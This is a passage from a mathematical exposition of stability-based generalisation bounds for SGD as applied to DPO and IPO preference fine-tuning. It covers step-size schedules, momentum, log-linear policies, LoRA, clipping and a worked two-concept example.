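More data helps very little, because n only divides an exponential. Ten times as many pairs offset an increase of only about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 in αsT. A learning-rate schedule doesn't change the form of the bound much either. If the step sizes vary, the product of the factors 1 + α_t·s replaces (1 + αs)^T, and this product is at most exp( s · (α_1 + … + α_T) ).

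Hardt and colleagues did not state the constant-step formula, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the same technique gives an exponential bound. They also prove that no general argument can give a bound without exponential growth, because for some smooth non-convex losses and a suitable constant step size, ε_stab is at least e^(aT/2)/n² for a constant a > 0 and every T > n. The losses in their proof have to be unbounded, since ε_stab cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1. Still, a better bound for neural networks needs some further property of the loss or the data.

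### Step sizes that shrink as c/t

Hardt and colleagues proved their non-convex theorem for step sizes of at most c/t at step t. The total step size then grows only like c · ln T, so the exponential in the total step size becomes a power of T. Their proof also uses the fact that SGD usually trains for some time before it reaches the changed pair.

Choose any step t_0 ≤ n. The chance that the run has met the changed pair by then is at most t_0/n, and if it has, the losses differ by at most 1, because the theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1. Otherwise the two runs are still identical at step t_0. Only then can they begin to separate, and by that time the steps have become small. Adding the two cases gives

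ε_stab ≤ t_0/n + (2L²/(s(n − 1))) · (T/t_0)^(sc).

A later t_0 raises the first term and lowers the second. Choosing t_0 to balance them yields Theorem 3.12 of Hardt and colleagues:

ε_stab ≤ ( (1 + 1/(sc)) / (n − 1) ) · (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) · T^(sc/(sc+1)).

Suppose L = 1, s = 10 and c = 0.1, and the run takes 60,000 steps on 60,000 pairs. The bound is smallest, at 0.0037, when t_0 is about 110. The chance that the run uses the changed pair in the first 110 steps is less than 0.2%. Without accounting for this likely delay, the product of the expansion factors is 60,001 and the bound is 0.2, over fifty times larger. The exponent of T in the bound is always below 1, so T can grow faster than n without making the bound vacuous, though the margin narrows as sc grows.

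Large batches weaken this argument, since the probability that t_0 updates of b pairs each use the changed pair can be as high as b·t_0/n. Full-batch gradient descent uses the changed pair in its first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for this method on non-convex losses.

Zhang and colleagues improve the 2016 theorem's bound for c/t step sizes. When SGD goes through the data in shuffled order with step size a/(st), for a small constant a, their bound is 2L²T^a/n^(1+a). After a fixed number of passes, this is of order 1/n, compared with n^(−1/(1+a)) from the 2016 theorem. A matching lower bound shows that the new rate can't be improved for small a.

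The bigger problem is that developers rarely use c/t schedules, which train slowly. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier faster and to higher accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t. They prove a stability bound for the slower decay in homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive constant k multiplies the output by a fixed power of k. The predicted class depends on the output's sign, and therefore only on the direction of the weight vector. For 1/√t steps, the power is three, so the gradient shrinks with the square of the weights' size. Training on their loss shrinks the weights, and as they shrink, each step changes their direction less. The effective step size can therefore shrink like 1/t while the nominal one shrinks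 like 1/√t. This argument doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where the loss depends on the size of the reward margin as well as its sign.

### What few training steps buy

The bounds in "Train faster, generalize better" depend mainly on total step size. Halving the step size α and doubling the number of steps T leaves the convex bound unchanged and barely changes the constant-step bound. A run of 100 large steps can therefore have a worse guarantee than one of 10,000 tiny steps.

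A small total step size also limits what the policy can learn. One step moves the parameters by at most αL, so T steps change the loss on any pair by at most L²αT. To lower the average DPO loss by 0.3 from its starting value of 0.693, αT must be at least 0.3/L². In the convex case, the stability bound at this minimum αT is 0.6/n, or 0.00001 for 60,000 pairs, so learning and stability are easily compatible.

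In the non-convex case, the same run has a product αsT of at least 0.3 · s/L². The product is 3 and the bound only 0.00006 if s/L² is 10, but they rise to 30 and into the millions if s/L² is 100. These are best cases because they assume every gradient has the maximum length L. If typical gradients are a tenth as long, the loss falls about a hundred times more slowly, so the run needs a hundred times the total step size.

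Some common training techniques change the constants. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay at rate μ lowers the expansion factor from 1 + αs to 1 + α(s − μ). Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, limits how much the changed pair adds to the distance between parameters. It doesn't reduce the second factor of L, which converts that distance into a difference in loss, because clipping doesn't change the loss function. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists a separate stability analysis of clipped SGD for smooth convex losses.

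Hardt and colleagues also measured the parameter distance between pairs of networks trained with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. They used image classifiers and a small recurrent language model. The distance grew more slowly than linearly in the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and it tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. On an image classifier trained with constant step sizes, halving the step size roughly halved the gap. The networks ended up much further apart when the changed example appeared early in an epoch instead of late, as the argument that a later first encounter limits divergence would suggest.

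The exponential bound is pessimistic because it assumes that, for every training pair, the difference between the two runs always points in the direction of most negative curvature. The experiments suggest that this is far from typical, but they cannot replace the bound because uniform stability must hold for all datasets, and they tested only a handful.

### One pass or several?

A single pass over the data has a much simpler guarantee that doesn't require stability. Suppose we visit the pairs in random order and record the loss on each one just before training on it. At that moment the parameters depend only on the earlier pairs, so the next pair is a fresh draw and its expected loss equals the policy's expected population loss.

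The average of the n recorded losses is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average population loss of the policies that produced them. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) introduced this procedure as *progressive validation* in *Beating the Holdout* and showed that it is in many ways as good as a held-out test set. It works for any architecture and optimiser. Most training software already logs the loss of each batch before the update, so the training curve of the first epoch estimates population loss.

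The estimate is also precise. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001), in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, derived high-probability bounds of this kind for arbitrary online algorithms by elementary means. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, in its version for sequences like this one, gives

average population loss ≤ average recorded loss + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

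with probability at least 1 − δ. With 60,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.005. The loss can even be the all-or-nothing error rate, which uniform stability cannot handle. The pairs still have to be independent, however. If six pairs share a prompt and the run has already trained on one of them, the other five are no longer fresh.

This guarantee applies to the policies produced during training, but a developer usually wants the last one. With a convex loss, averaging the parameters solves the problem, because the averaged policy's loss is at most the average of the losses. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) proposes weights that are never worse than picking a policy from the run at random, and better when population loss changes a lot early in training. Without convexity, one can restrict the average to the end of the run. The last 6,000 pairs give an estimate for the last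 6,000 policies with an extra term of 0.016. This estimate is informative if the policy has nearly stopped changing.

The argument fails on a second pass because the policy has already trained on every pair. The recorded losses are then likely to underestimate the loss on new pairs, so the bound has to come from stability instead. How much the extra passes can weaken that bound depends on the smoothness of the loss function.

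For smooth convex losses the damage is mild. If the developer averages the parameters over the run and chooses the step size well, Hardt and colleagues bound the expected population loss by the expected minimum of the training loss plus

(DL/√n) · √( (n + 2T)/T ),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the parameters with the lowest training loss. The square root falls from 1.73 after one pass to 1.41 after very many. Additional passes do no harm to this bound because the recommended step size shrinks as T grows, so that the total step size levels off.

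If the convex loss is non-smooth, even a shared pair can push the runs apart, because two almost identical parameter vectors can have gradients that differ by 2L at a kink. Convexity only guarantees that each such step raises the squared distance by at most 4α²L². After T steps this can add 2αL√T to the distance, with no factor of 1/n. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) proves upper and lower bounds showing that SGD can be less stable on such losses than on smooth ones. With L = 1, α = 1/√n and two passes over 60,000 pairs, the smooth bound is 0.016, while the extra non-smooth term is 2.8.

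*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that this instability can raise the population loss from nearly optimal to a constant amount above the optimum in a single additional pass. This can happen however large n is, when training uses the step size that is optimal for one pass. The paper's construction has about 500 parameters per training example, a ratio that large language models easily exceed. But it is a worst case, designed so that the second pass moves the parameters towards a solution that fits only the training set.

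They also found convex problems where a policy trained for one pass has a near-optimal population loss but a much higher loss on its own training set, so its generalisation gap is large and negative. A stability bound limits the gap in both directions, so it must also be large and cannot explain why the policy does well on new data. Vansover-Hager and colleagues conclude that, in this non-smooth setting, stability bounds are ineffective during the first pass and become tight after the second. What happens partway through the second pass remains open, and the smooth case is not yet fully understood.

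### The starting point

The constants L and s are maxima over all parameters and all pairs, but fine-tuning starts from one particular model. In *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017) used an average over the data distribution instead of the worst case. Their non-convex bound for c/t step sizes replaces s in the exponent with a quantity that is never larger than s. This quantity combines the average curvature at the starting point, how far the starting loss is above the best achievable loss, and the noise in the gradients. The guarantee is better when training starts in a flat region with a low loss.

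They tested this on a network with 18,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Their bound was about ten times tighter than the one from Hardt and colleagues, and even tighter when training started from a partly trained network. Even in a network this small, the largest gradient they observed had length 79 and the largest curvature was 1,692.

This appears well suited to preference tuning, which always starts from a trained model, but only part of the advantage carries over to DPO. The reference policy has a DPO loss of 0.693 on every pair regardless of its quality, so a better one does not lower the starting loss. Any benefit has to come from lower curvature, less noisy gradients or a higher minimum loss. Kuzborskij and Lampert's theorem also covers at most one pass over the data, where the recorded losses already estimate population loss without any assumption about curvature.

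### Momentum

Most practical optimisers do not follow the latest gradient alone. With momentum, the update adds up past gradients with decaying weights:

m_t = ρ · m_{t−1} + ∇ℓ(θ_t; z_t),  θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α · m_t,

where ρ is usually close to 0.9. The gradient of the changed pair now affects many later steps. Its total weight is 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ), or ten at ρ = 0.9. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation.

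*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) shows that, for smooth convex losses and the same α, momentum worsens the paper's stability bound by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), which is about 32 at ρ = 0.9. Much of this factor arises because momentum lengthens the steps. If the developer reduces α in proportion to 1 − ρ, so that each gradient has the same total effect as it would without momentum, the remaining factor is of order 1/(1 − ρ)^(1/2), or about 3. With suitable step sizes, SGD with momentum still reaches the optimal 1/√n rate for population loss.

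The result bounds the root-mean-square distance between the two runs' parameters over random datasets, a form of on-average stability. This allows Lei and colleagues to drop the Lipschitz assumption and use the training losses along the run instead. Uniform stability can be much worse. Lei and colleagues describe a smooth convex problem, built by Attia and Koren, on which Nesterov's accelerated method, a full-batch algorithm whose momentum increases during training, becomes unstable exponentially fast. Lei and colleagues prove that the average instability of the stochastic version grows at most polynomially, even if its momentum varies over time. Their theorems do not cover non-convex losses, or optimisers such as Adam, which also rescale each coordinate of the gradient.

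## Which assumptions does the DPO loss satisfy?

Whether DPO meets the assumptions of the stability theorems for SGD depends on the form of the policy. The simplest case is a log-linear policy, where we can check the assumptions by hand.

### Log-linear policies

A *log-linear policy* describes each prompt and response by a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), and learns only the weights θ on these features:

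π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) ) / Z_θ(x).

For the email to the professor, one feature might measure politeness and another length. At θ = 0 the policy is the reference policy. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the normalising constant Z_θ(x) cancels from the reward margin. With Δφ = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l), what remains is

m = β θ · Δφ and ℓ(θ; z) = log( 1 + e^(−β θ · Δφ) ).

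DPO is then logistic regression on feature differences. The gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) are

∇ℓ = −β σ(−m) Δφ and ∇²ℓ = β² σ(m) σ(−m) Δφ Δφᵀ.

The Hessian is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex. Since σ(−m) is below 1 and σ(m)σ(−m) is at most 1/4, the constants are

L = β‖Δφ‖ and s = β²‖Δφ‖²/4,

where ‖Δφ‖ stands for the greatest length that any pair's feature difference can have.

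Some real training set-ups have exactly this form. Im and Li analyse one in which the developer trains only the model's output layer and each response is a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". Another is the reward model in RLHF, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a language model with an added linear layer that outputs the reward. If the developer freezes everything except that layer, the reward is a linear score of fixed features, and the formulas hold with β = 1 for responses of any length.

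### The convex bound in numbers

Suppose that β = 0.1 and every feature vector has length 1, so Δφ has length at most 2. Then L = 0.2 and s = 0.01. One pass over 60,000 preference pairs with step size 1, far below the limit of 2/s = 200, gives

ε_stab ≤ 2L² · αT/n = 2 · 0.04 · 1 = 0.08.

The expected population loss is therefore at most 0.08 above the expected training loss, which starts at 0.69. Because n cancels, the bound would be the same for 600 pairs.

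A smaller step size gives a tighter bound and can still be enough for learning. In the most favourable case, where every pair has the same Δφ of length 2, one pass with step size 0.01 brings the margin to about 3.1 and the loss to 0.045, with a bound of 0.0008. In real data, Δφ points in different directions for different pairs, so learning takes longer.

At a fixed step size α, lowering β reduces the stability bound, because L² shrinks with β², but it also slows learning. Each SGD step adds αβ²σ(−m)Δφ to βθ, so the margins and the bound depend on α and β only through αβ². Halving β and quadrupling α therefore gives the same margins, losses and bound. The only difference is that θ and the policy's log-probability ratios move twice as far.

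Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured how β affects the gradient in a language model with four billion parameters. At the first step, the average gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. With a fixed learning rate, the policy's KL divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at even smaller values the policy barely moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this effect because they rescale the gradient.

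The policy can also be less stable than the loss. In the worked example, replacing one pair moves any reward margin by at most 0.08 on average. The margin is β times a log-probability ratio, so with β = 0.1 the log-probability ratio can move by up to 0.8, which changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of 2.2.

None of this requires the Bradley–Terry model to be true. Under that model, differences between scores must add up to zero around any three responses, but human preferences may violate this even when they rank the responses consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the violation can leave DPO with an excess loss that a larger language model cannot remove. This excess affects the loss on training pairs and new pairs alike, so it does not by itself widen the generalisation gap.

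### What fails even for a log-linear policy

The DPO loss has no upper limit, because on a pair with a large negative margin it is roughly the size of that margin. The swapping proof still works, but the high-probability bounds and the theorem for c/t step sizes require losses between 0 and 1. Rescaling the loss would not help much, because θ in the worked example can in principle reach a length of 12,000, which allows losses of up to 2,400. It is better to train on the DPO loss but measure generalisation with a bounded one. In the worked example, a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1 has ε_stab of at most 0.08, by the same calculation as for the margins.

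The loss is also not strongly convex. A single pair produces curvature only along its own Δφ. Even there, the curvature shrinks as training increases the margin m, because the factor σ(m)σ(−m) falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.0066 at m = 5.

Averaging over many pairs can fill in the missing directions under conditions given in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026). The parameters must stay in a bounded set, θ must exclude directions that change no margin, and the labelled pairs must cover every remaining direction. Pairs of near-duplicate responses fail to provide this coverage. Under these and some further conditions, Han and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, the DPO policy's KL-penalised reward falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/n.

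However, this curvature is weak for proving stability. With 1,000 features and Δφ of length at most 2, the average curvature in the least-covered direction is at most β² · (1/4) · 4/1,000 = 0.00001. Even if the strongly convex theorem required only average curvature, rather than curvature on every pair, its bound would be 2L²/(γn) = 0.13, which is worse than the plain convex bound for one pass.

### Separable preferences

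Preferences are *separable* if some direction u satisfies u · Δφ > 0 for every training pair. Moving θ along u then raises every margin, so the training loss, like the loss on a single pair, has no finite minimiser.

Separability is easy to achieve with many features. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, a single u can satisfy u · Δφ = 1 for every pair, whatever the labels are. Contradictory labels on the same two responses make separability impossible. So does a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the three feature differences add up to zero and cannot all have a positive product with u.

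Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, show that separability can be good for stability. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks along with the loss itself: for log-linear DPO, ‖∇ℓ‖ ≤ L · ℓ. A pair that the policy already fits well therefore hardly moves the parameters. Putting this into the growth recursion gives, with our constants,

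expected gap ≤ (2L²αT/n) · (average training loss along the run),

where the average is itself an expected value. This is the earlier convex bound multiplied by the average training loss. If that average is 0.3, the bound of 0.08 becomes 0.024. The result holds for the last parameters of full-batch gradient descent and for the averaged parameters of SGD. It uses a form of on-average stability, in which the change in parameters is an average over which example is left out.

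If a direction u of length 1 separates every pair that the distribution can produce, with u · Δφ at least κ, the training loss falls quickly enough to keep the whole bound small. For gradient descent with a suitable constant step size and features scaled to a standard length, Schliserman and Koren bound the expected population loss by a multiple of

(log² T)/(κ²T) + (log² T)/(κ²n).

The second term grows only as (log T)², whereas the usual convex bound grows linearly with T. A lower training loss also tightens the bound on the gap, so there is no trade-off between the two.

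This result is less reassuring for preference data than for ordinary classification because it assumes that the labels in the whole distribution are separable, which rules out disagreement between labellers. If labellers reverse every preference 20% of the time, no policy can have a population loss below 0.50. A policy that fits every training label almost perfectly then has a gap of at least about 0.5. The convex bound still limits how quickly the gap can grow. In the worked example, the gap can't reach 0.5 before step 375,000, which is more than six passes over the data.

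The other problem is the length of θ, which doesn't affect the labels a linear classifier predicts. Schliserman and Koren cite earlier work showing that the direction of θ converges to the one that separates the data by the widest margin, even as θ grows without limit. But length does affect a log-linear policy, because θ appears in an exponent. As θ grows, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so it may lose all the variety of the reference policy even if it ranks new pairs very well.

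### IPO's finite target

IPO avoids this collapse. Azar and colleagues trained policies on three responses, labelling each pair once, with all labels consistent with a single ranking. As in their two-response example, the DPO policy converged to the top-ranked response at every KL strength, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference policy when the KL strength was high.

For log-linear policies, minimising the IPO loss (m − 1/2)² is ordinary linear regression, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives the solution in closed form:

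θ = (1/(2β)) · (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ1,

where the rows of X are the feature differences and 1 is a vector of ones. The formula requires the feature differences to span every direction. If they do not, IPO still has finite minimisers but more than one. Azar and colleagues give the example of three responses of which the data compare only two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the third free.

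IPO violates at least one of the assumptions that DPO violates, and it also violates the Lipschitz assumption, which DPO satisfies. Its gradient, 2(m − 1/2)βΔφ, grows as the margin m moves away from its target of 1/2, so no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for all parameters. If margins stay between −2 and 2 in the worked example, L is 1.0, compared with 0.2 for DPO, and the convex bound is 25 times larger. IPO's smoothness constant is 2β²‖Δφ‖², eight times DPO's.

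A finite target also does not guarantee uniform stability. Suppose that one training pair has a feature difference of length 0.01 in a direction where no other pair differs. The exact IPO solution at β = 0.1 sets the weight in that direction to 500 to give this pair a margin of 1/2. A new pair with a difference of length 2 in the same direction then gets a margin of 100 because of that one training example. IPO prevents infinite margins on the training pairs, but preventing very large margins on other pairs requires further regularisation or early stopping.

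### Penalties on the policy and on the parameters

The KL penalty in RLHF makes the objective strongly convex in the policy's probabilities, but not in the model's parameters. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves that negative entropy, the part of the KL divergence that supplies the curvature, is strongly convex for probability densities below a fixed limit. Stability proofs for SGD track the distance between parameters, so they can't rely on strong convexity in the probabilities.

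Take two responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, and let v be the difference between their scores. The KL penalty for diverging from the reference is 0 at v = 0 and rises towards log 2 ≈ 0.69 as v goes to plus or minus infinity. It cannot be convex in v, because a convex function on the whole line is either constant or unbounded. The penalty is almost flat when |v| is large, where we would most need it to pull two diverging runs back together. Some parameter changes, such as adding the same number to the score of every response, leave the policy and therefore the penalty unchanged.

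An explicit penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² on the distance from the reference parameters does provide strong convexity. Take γ = 0.001 in the worked example. The penalised training loss is 0.69 at θ = 0, so its minimiser lies within a distance of √(2 · 0.69/γ) ≈ 37, and the developer can project θ back into that region after each step without excluding it. Inside the region, the penalty adds at most 0.037 to the gradient, so L is at most 0.237. This gives

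ε_stab ≤ 2 · 0.237² / (0.001 · 60,000) ≈ 0.002

for any number of steps of a suitable constant size. The price is modest. Giving a well-aligned pair a margin of 2 requires θ of length 10, which costs 0.05 in penalty.

### Responses of more than one token

A real language model does not have one normalising constant per prompt. It normalises over the vocabulary at every token. Suppose we freeze the whole network except the output layer, which gives each vocabulary item v a weight vector w_v. If h_t is the network's internal summary of the prompt and the tokens before position t, then

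log π(y | x) = Σ_t [ w_(y_t) · h_t − log Σ_v exp( w_v · h_t ) ].

For single-token responses, both members of a pair have the same h_t, so their normalisers cancel. Longer responses share a context only until the first token where they differ. After that, each has its own summaries h_t and normalisers, and the normalisers remain in the reward margin.

Each normaliser is a convex function of the weights. The preferred response's normalisers enter the margin with a minus sign, which keeps the DPO loss convex, but the rejected response's normalisers enter with a plus sign, which can break convexity.

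Suppose the weights move along a line that changes only the score of the rejected response's last token, which starts with a probability of 50%. Linearly independent summaries make this possible. Lowering the score far enough brings the DPO loss close to 0. Raising it can increase the loss only from 0.69 to 0.73 at β = 0.1, because the token's probability cannot exceed 100%. The DPO loss is therefore not convex, since a convex function that is bounded along a whole line must be constant on it.

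The Hessian shows how serious the problem is. As *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, the second derivative of a softmax log-probability is minus the covariance of the features. The DPO Hessian is therefore

∇²ℓ = σ(m)σ(−m) ∇m∇mᵀ + βσ(−m)( C_w − C_l ),

where C_w and C_l add up the covariances over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. The first term is never negative and scales with β². The second can be negative and scales only with β, so lowering β reduces the harmful curvature more slowly than the harmless curvature.

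Suppose both responses have 500 tokens, each h_t has length 1 and β = 0.1. The gradient of one token's log-probability has length at most √2, so L can be as large as 0.1 · √2 · 1,000 ≈ 141, compared with 0.2 in the log-linear example. The positive part of the curvature can reach about 5,000, but the negative part is at most 25. If the step size is below about 0.0004, only the negative part pushes two runs apart, so we can replace s with 25 in the exponential bound. With a total step size αT = 0.01 and n = 60,000, the bound on ε_stab is 0.008. A short run can therefore have a useful bound even though output-layer training is not convex.

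The dependence on length also holds when the whole network is trained. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the DPO gradient for a prompt by the product of 8β, the maximum response length, a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the token scores, and the cube root of the *preference variance*. The preference variance measures how much the policy's predicted preferences vary between pairs of its own responses. It is zero at the reference policy, where every margin is zero, but Kruzhilov measured nonzero gradients there, so this factor cannot limit L for externally labelled pairs. The growth with length is also a worst case, because a token that the policy already predicts with near certainty contributes almost no gradient, and the contributions of different tokens partly cancel.

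Near the reference policy, the log-linear model is a reasonable approximation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expands the reward implied by a general smooth policy into a part that is linear in the parameters and a remainder. The remainder is at most β/2 times the curvature of the log-probability times the squared distance from the reference parameters. Further away, this bound no longer guarantees a small error, and Han and colleagues have to assume that the population DPO loss has a unique minimiser, because for general policies it may have several.

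### LoRA

Many developers fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W_0 and adds a product BA of two much thinner trainable matrices. Few trainable parameters help with capacity bounds, but the product BA creates problems for stability.

LoRA trains two matrices whose product is added to the original weights. If we replace these matrices with single numbers a and b, a simple version of the loss is log(1 + e^(−ab)). This loss is convex, Lipschitz and smooth as a function of the product ab, but it has none of these properties as a function of a and b jointly. It is not convex because at a = b = 0 the gradient vanishes, while the loss curves downward along a = b and upward along a = −b. It is not Lipschitz or smooth because at a = 0 the gradient has length |b|/2 and the curvature in the direction of a is b²/4, both of which grow without limit as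 b grows. So even DPO with single-token responses and a trainable output layer loses all three properties when LoRA replaces direct training of the weights.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, analyse general matrices. The local curvature grows with the squared size of A and B and with the gradient of the original loss, so they reduce the learning rate as the matrices grow to guarantee progress. They prove that the smallest squared gradient norm in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/log T, and as fast as 1/T if the matrices stay bounded. These results concern convergence, but the growing curvature is also a problem for the stability theorems, which need a finite s. LoRA has a finite s only in a bounded region. Mu and Klabjan also mention variants that train one matrix and freeze the other. The weights are then linear in the trainable matrix, which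 preserves smoothness and, in the single-token case, convexity.

Training all the weights of a deep network causes a similar problem, because the weights of each layer multiply the output of the previous layer.

### What clipping and weight decay repair

Hardt and colleagues consider gradient clipping only for steps on a single example. With mini-batches, the effect of clipping on stability depends on when it happens.

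With *per-example clipping*, the developer shortens each pair's gradient to at most length G and then averages over the batch. Replacing one pair in a batch of b pairs changes the update by at most 2αG/b. With *per-batch clipping*, which is more common, the developer averages first and then shortens the result. One pair with a very long gradient can dominate the average, and clipping then preserves its direction while shrinking the other pairs' contributions. Replacing that pair can change the update by as much as 2αG, which is 64 times the per-example limit for a batch of 64. This can happen in the 500-token example, where one gradient can have length 141 and G might be 1.

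Per-batch clipping can also push two runs apart on a shared batch, even if the loss is convex. The runs' gradients may differ in length, so clipping rescales them by different factors, and the clipped update may no longer be a gradient step on any convex loss. For a log-linear policy, per-example clipping avoids this problem, because shortening a gradient along Δφ is equivalent to using another convex loss with a gentler slope.

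Both kinds of clipping keep the parameters in a bounded region during a finite run. T steps of plain SGD move them by at most αTG. For LoRA, this makes L and s finite, although they may be large. Adding weight decay at rate μ keeps A and B within G/μ of zero for any number of steps, provided they start within that distance. With G = 1 and μ = 0.1, the distance is 10.

Weight decay at rate μ makes a convex loss strongly convex, as an explicit penalty with γ = μ does. It makes a non-convex loss strongly convex only if μ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative curvature. In the 500-token example, that could require a rate of up to 25, whereas developers usually choose values well below 1. Ordinary weight decay pulls the trained parameters towards zero, which corresponds to the reference policy for a log-linear policy or LoRA adapters. When a developer trains all the weights, it pulls them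 away from the pretrained model.

Neither technique makes the DPO loss bounded or convex. The table compares the assumptions across settings, without clipping, weight decay or other penalties.

| Assumption | DPO, log-linear | IPO, log-linear | DPO, output layer only, long responses | DPO, LoRA or whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in θ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finite L | Yes: β‖Δφ‖ | Only if margins stay bounded | Yes, but grows with response length | Only in a bounded region |
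| Finite s | Yes: β²‖Δφ‖²/4 | Yes: 2β²‖Δφ‖² | Yes, but grows with up to the square of response length | Only in a bounded region, with smooth activations |
| Strongly convex on every pair | No | No | No | No |
| Bounded loss | No | No | No | No |
| Finite minimiser when the policy can fit every label | No | Yes | No | No |

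## What can be proved about DPO after only a few gradient steps?

When DPO trains only the output layer and every response is a single token, we can calculate how each reward margin grows and so predict which new pairs the policy will rank correctly. Im and Li use this calculation, which does not rely on stability, in a series of papers. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), they showed that the loss falls faster when the distributions of preferred and rejected responses are further apart. Their later 2024 preprint on DPO bounded the error rate on new pairs, which is the share with a zero or negative reward margin.

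That preprint concluded only that DPO ranks new pairs accurately under certain conditions. The published NeurIPS version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025), focuses on the number of distinct values in the data and derives a scaling law for how many examples each value needs. It also extends the argument to other losses, such as IPO, in the main text. The main limitation it gives is different too, namely that the theory covers only new pairs from the training distribution.

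### How one pair moves another pair's margin

Let g(x) be the feature vector that the frozen part of the network computes from the prompt, W the weights of the output layer, and W_0 their values in the reference policy. The vector y_w has a 1 in the position of the preferred token and 0 elsewhere, and y_l marks the rejected token in the same way. The normalisers cancel, so the margin of pair j is

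m_j = β (y_w,j − y_l,j)ᵀ (W − W_0) g(x_j).

One full-batch gradient step of size α adds this matrix to W:

(αβ/n) · Σ_i σ(−m_i) (y_w,i − y_l,i) g(x_i)ᵀ.

Substituting it into the margin formula gives

change in m_j = (αβ²/n) · Σ_i σ(−m_i) · A_ij · G_ij,

where A_ij = (y_w,i − y_l,i) · (y_w,j − y_l,j) and G_ij = g(x_i) · g(x_j).

A_ij compares the answers in pairs i and j. It is 2 if they have the same preferred and the same rejected token, −2 if the two tokens are swapped, and 0 if they share no tokens. G_ij measures the similarity of their prompts' features. A pair with the opposite answer and opposite features also helps, because A_ij and G_ij are both negative and their product is positive. Learning to answer "No" to one statement can therefore teach the policy to answer "Yes" to its opposite.

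During training only the factors σ(−m_i) change. Each starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4 only when its margin reaches ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At that margin the DPO loss is 0.29, down from 0.69 at the start. Im and Li stop training before any training margin exceeds ln 3, so every pair's weight stays between 1/4 and 1/2. They use *gradient flow*, the limit of ever smaller steps, in which the total step size αT corresponds to time.

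If training also changes the rest of the network, g(x) changes too, and the equation no longer holds exactly. For responses of several tokens, Im and Li derive a similar equation for each token, but it has extra terms containing probabilities that change during training. They do not prove an error bound for that case.

### A two-concept example

Suppose half of the training statements concern risk aversion and half concern agreeableness. The policy should accept cautious and agreeable statements and reject their opposites. It answers "Yes" or "No" for risk aversion and "True" or "False" for agreeableness, so the two concepts share no tokens. Each statement has three features: a component common to all statements, a risk-aversion score and an agreeableness score.

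| Statement | Features | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (0.5, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Risk-seeking | (0.5, −1, 0) | No |
| Agreeable | (0.5, 0, 1) | True |
| Disagreeable | (0.5, 0, −1) | False |

Each kind of statement makes up a quarter of the data. For a cautious statement, the product A_ij · G_ij is 2 · 1.25 = 2.5 with another cautious statement, (−2) · (−0.75) = 1.5 with a risk-seeking one, and 0 with the other two kinds. The average over the data is 1, and by symmetry it is the same for every other statement. Each step therefore raises every margin by αβ²σ(−m).

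With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the first step raises the margins by 0.005. After 44 steps they reach 0.21, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.594. With K concepts instead of two, the average influence would be 2/K, because a smaller share of the data would concern each concept. Margins would still grow in the right direction, but more slowly.

The training data's average influence on a new, mildly cautious statement with features (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is (1.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3, so the statement's margin after 44 steps is 0.3 · 0.21 = 0.06. The common component cancels out, and the agreeableness score has no effect. However long training continues, the policy misranks a new cautious statement only if the statement's risk-aversion score is zero or negative.

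### The two theorems

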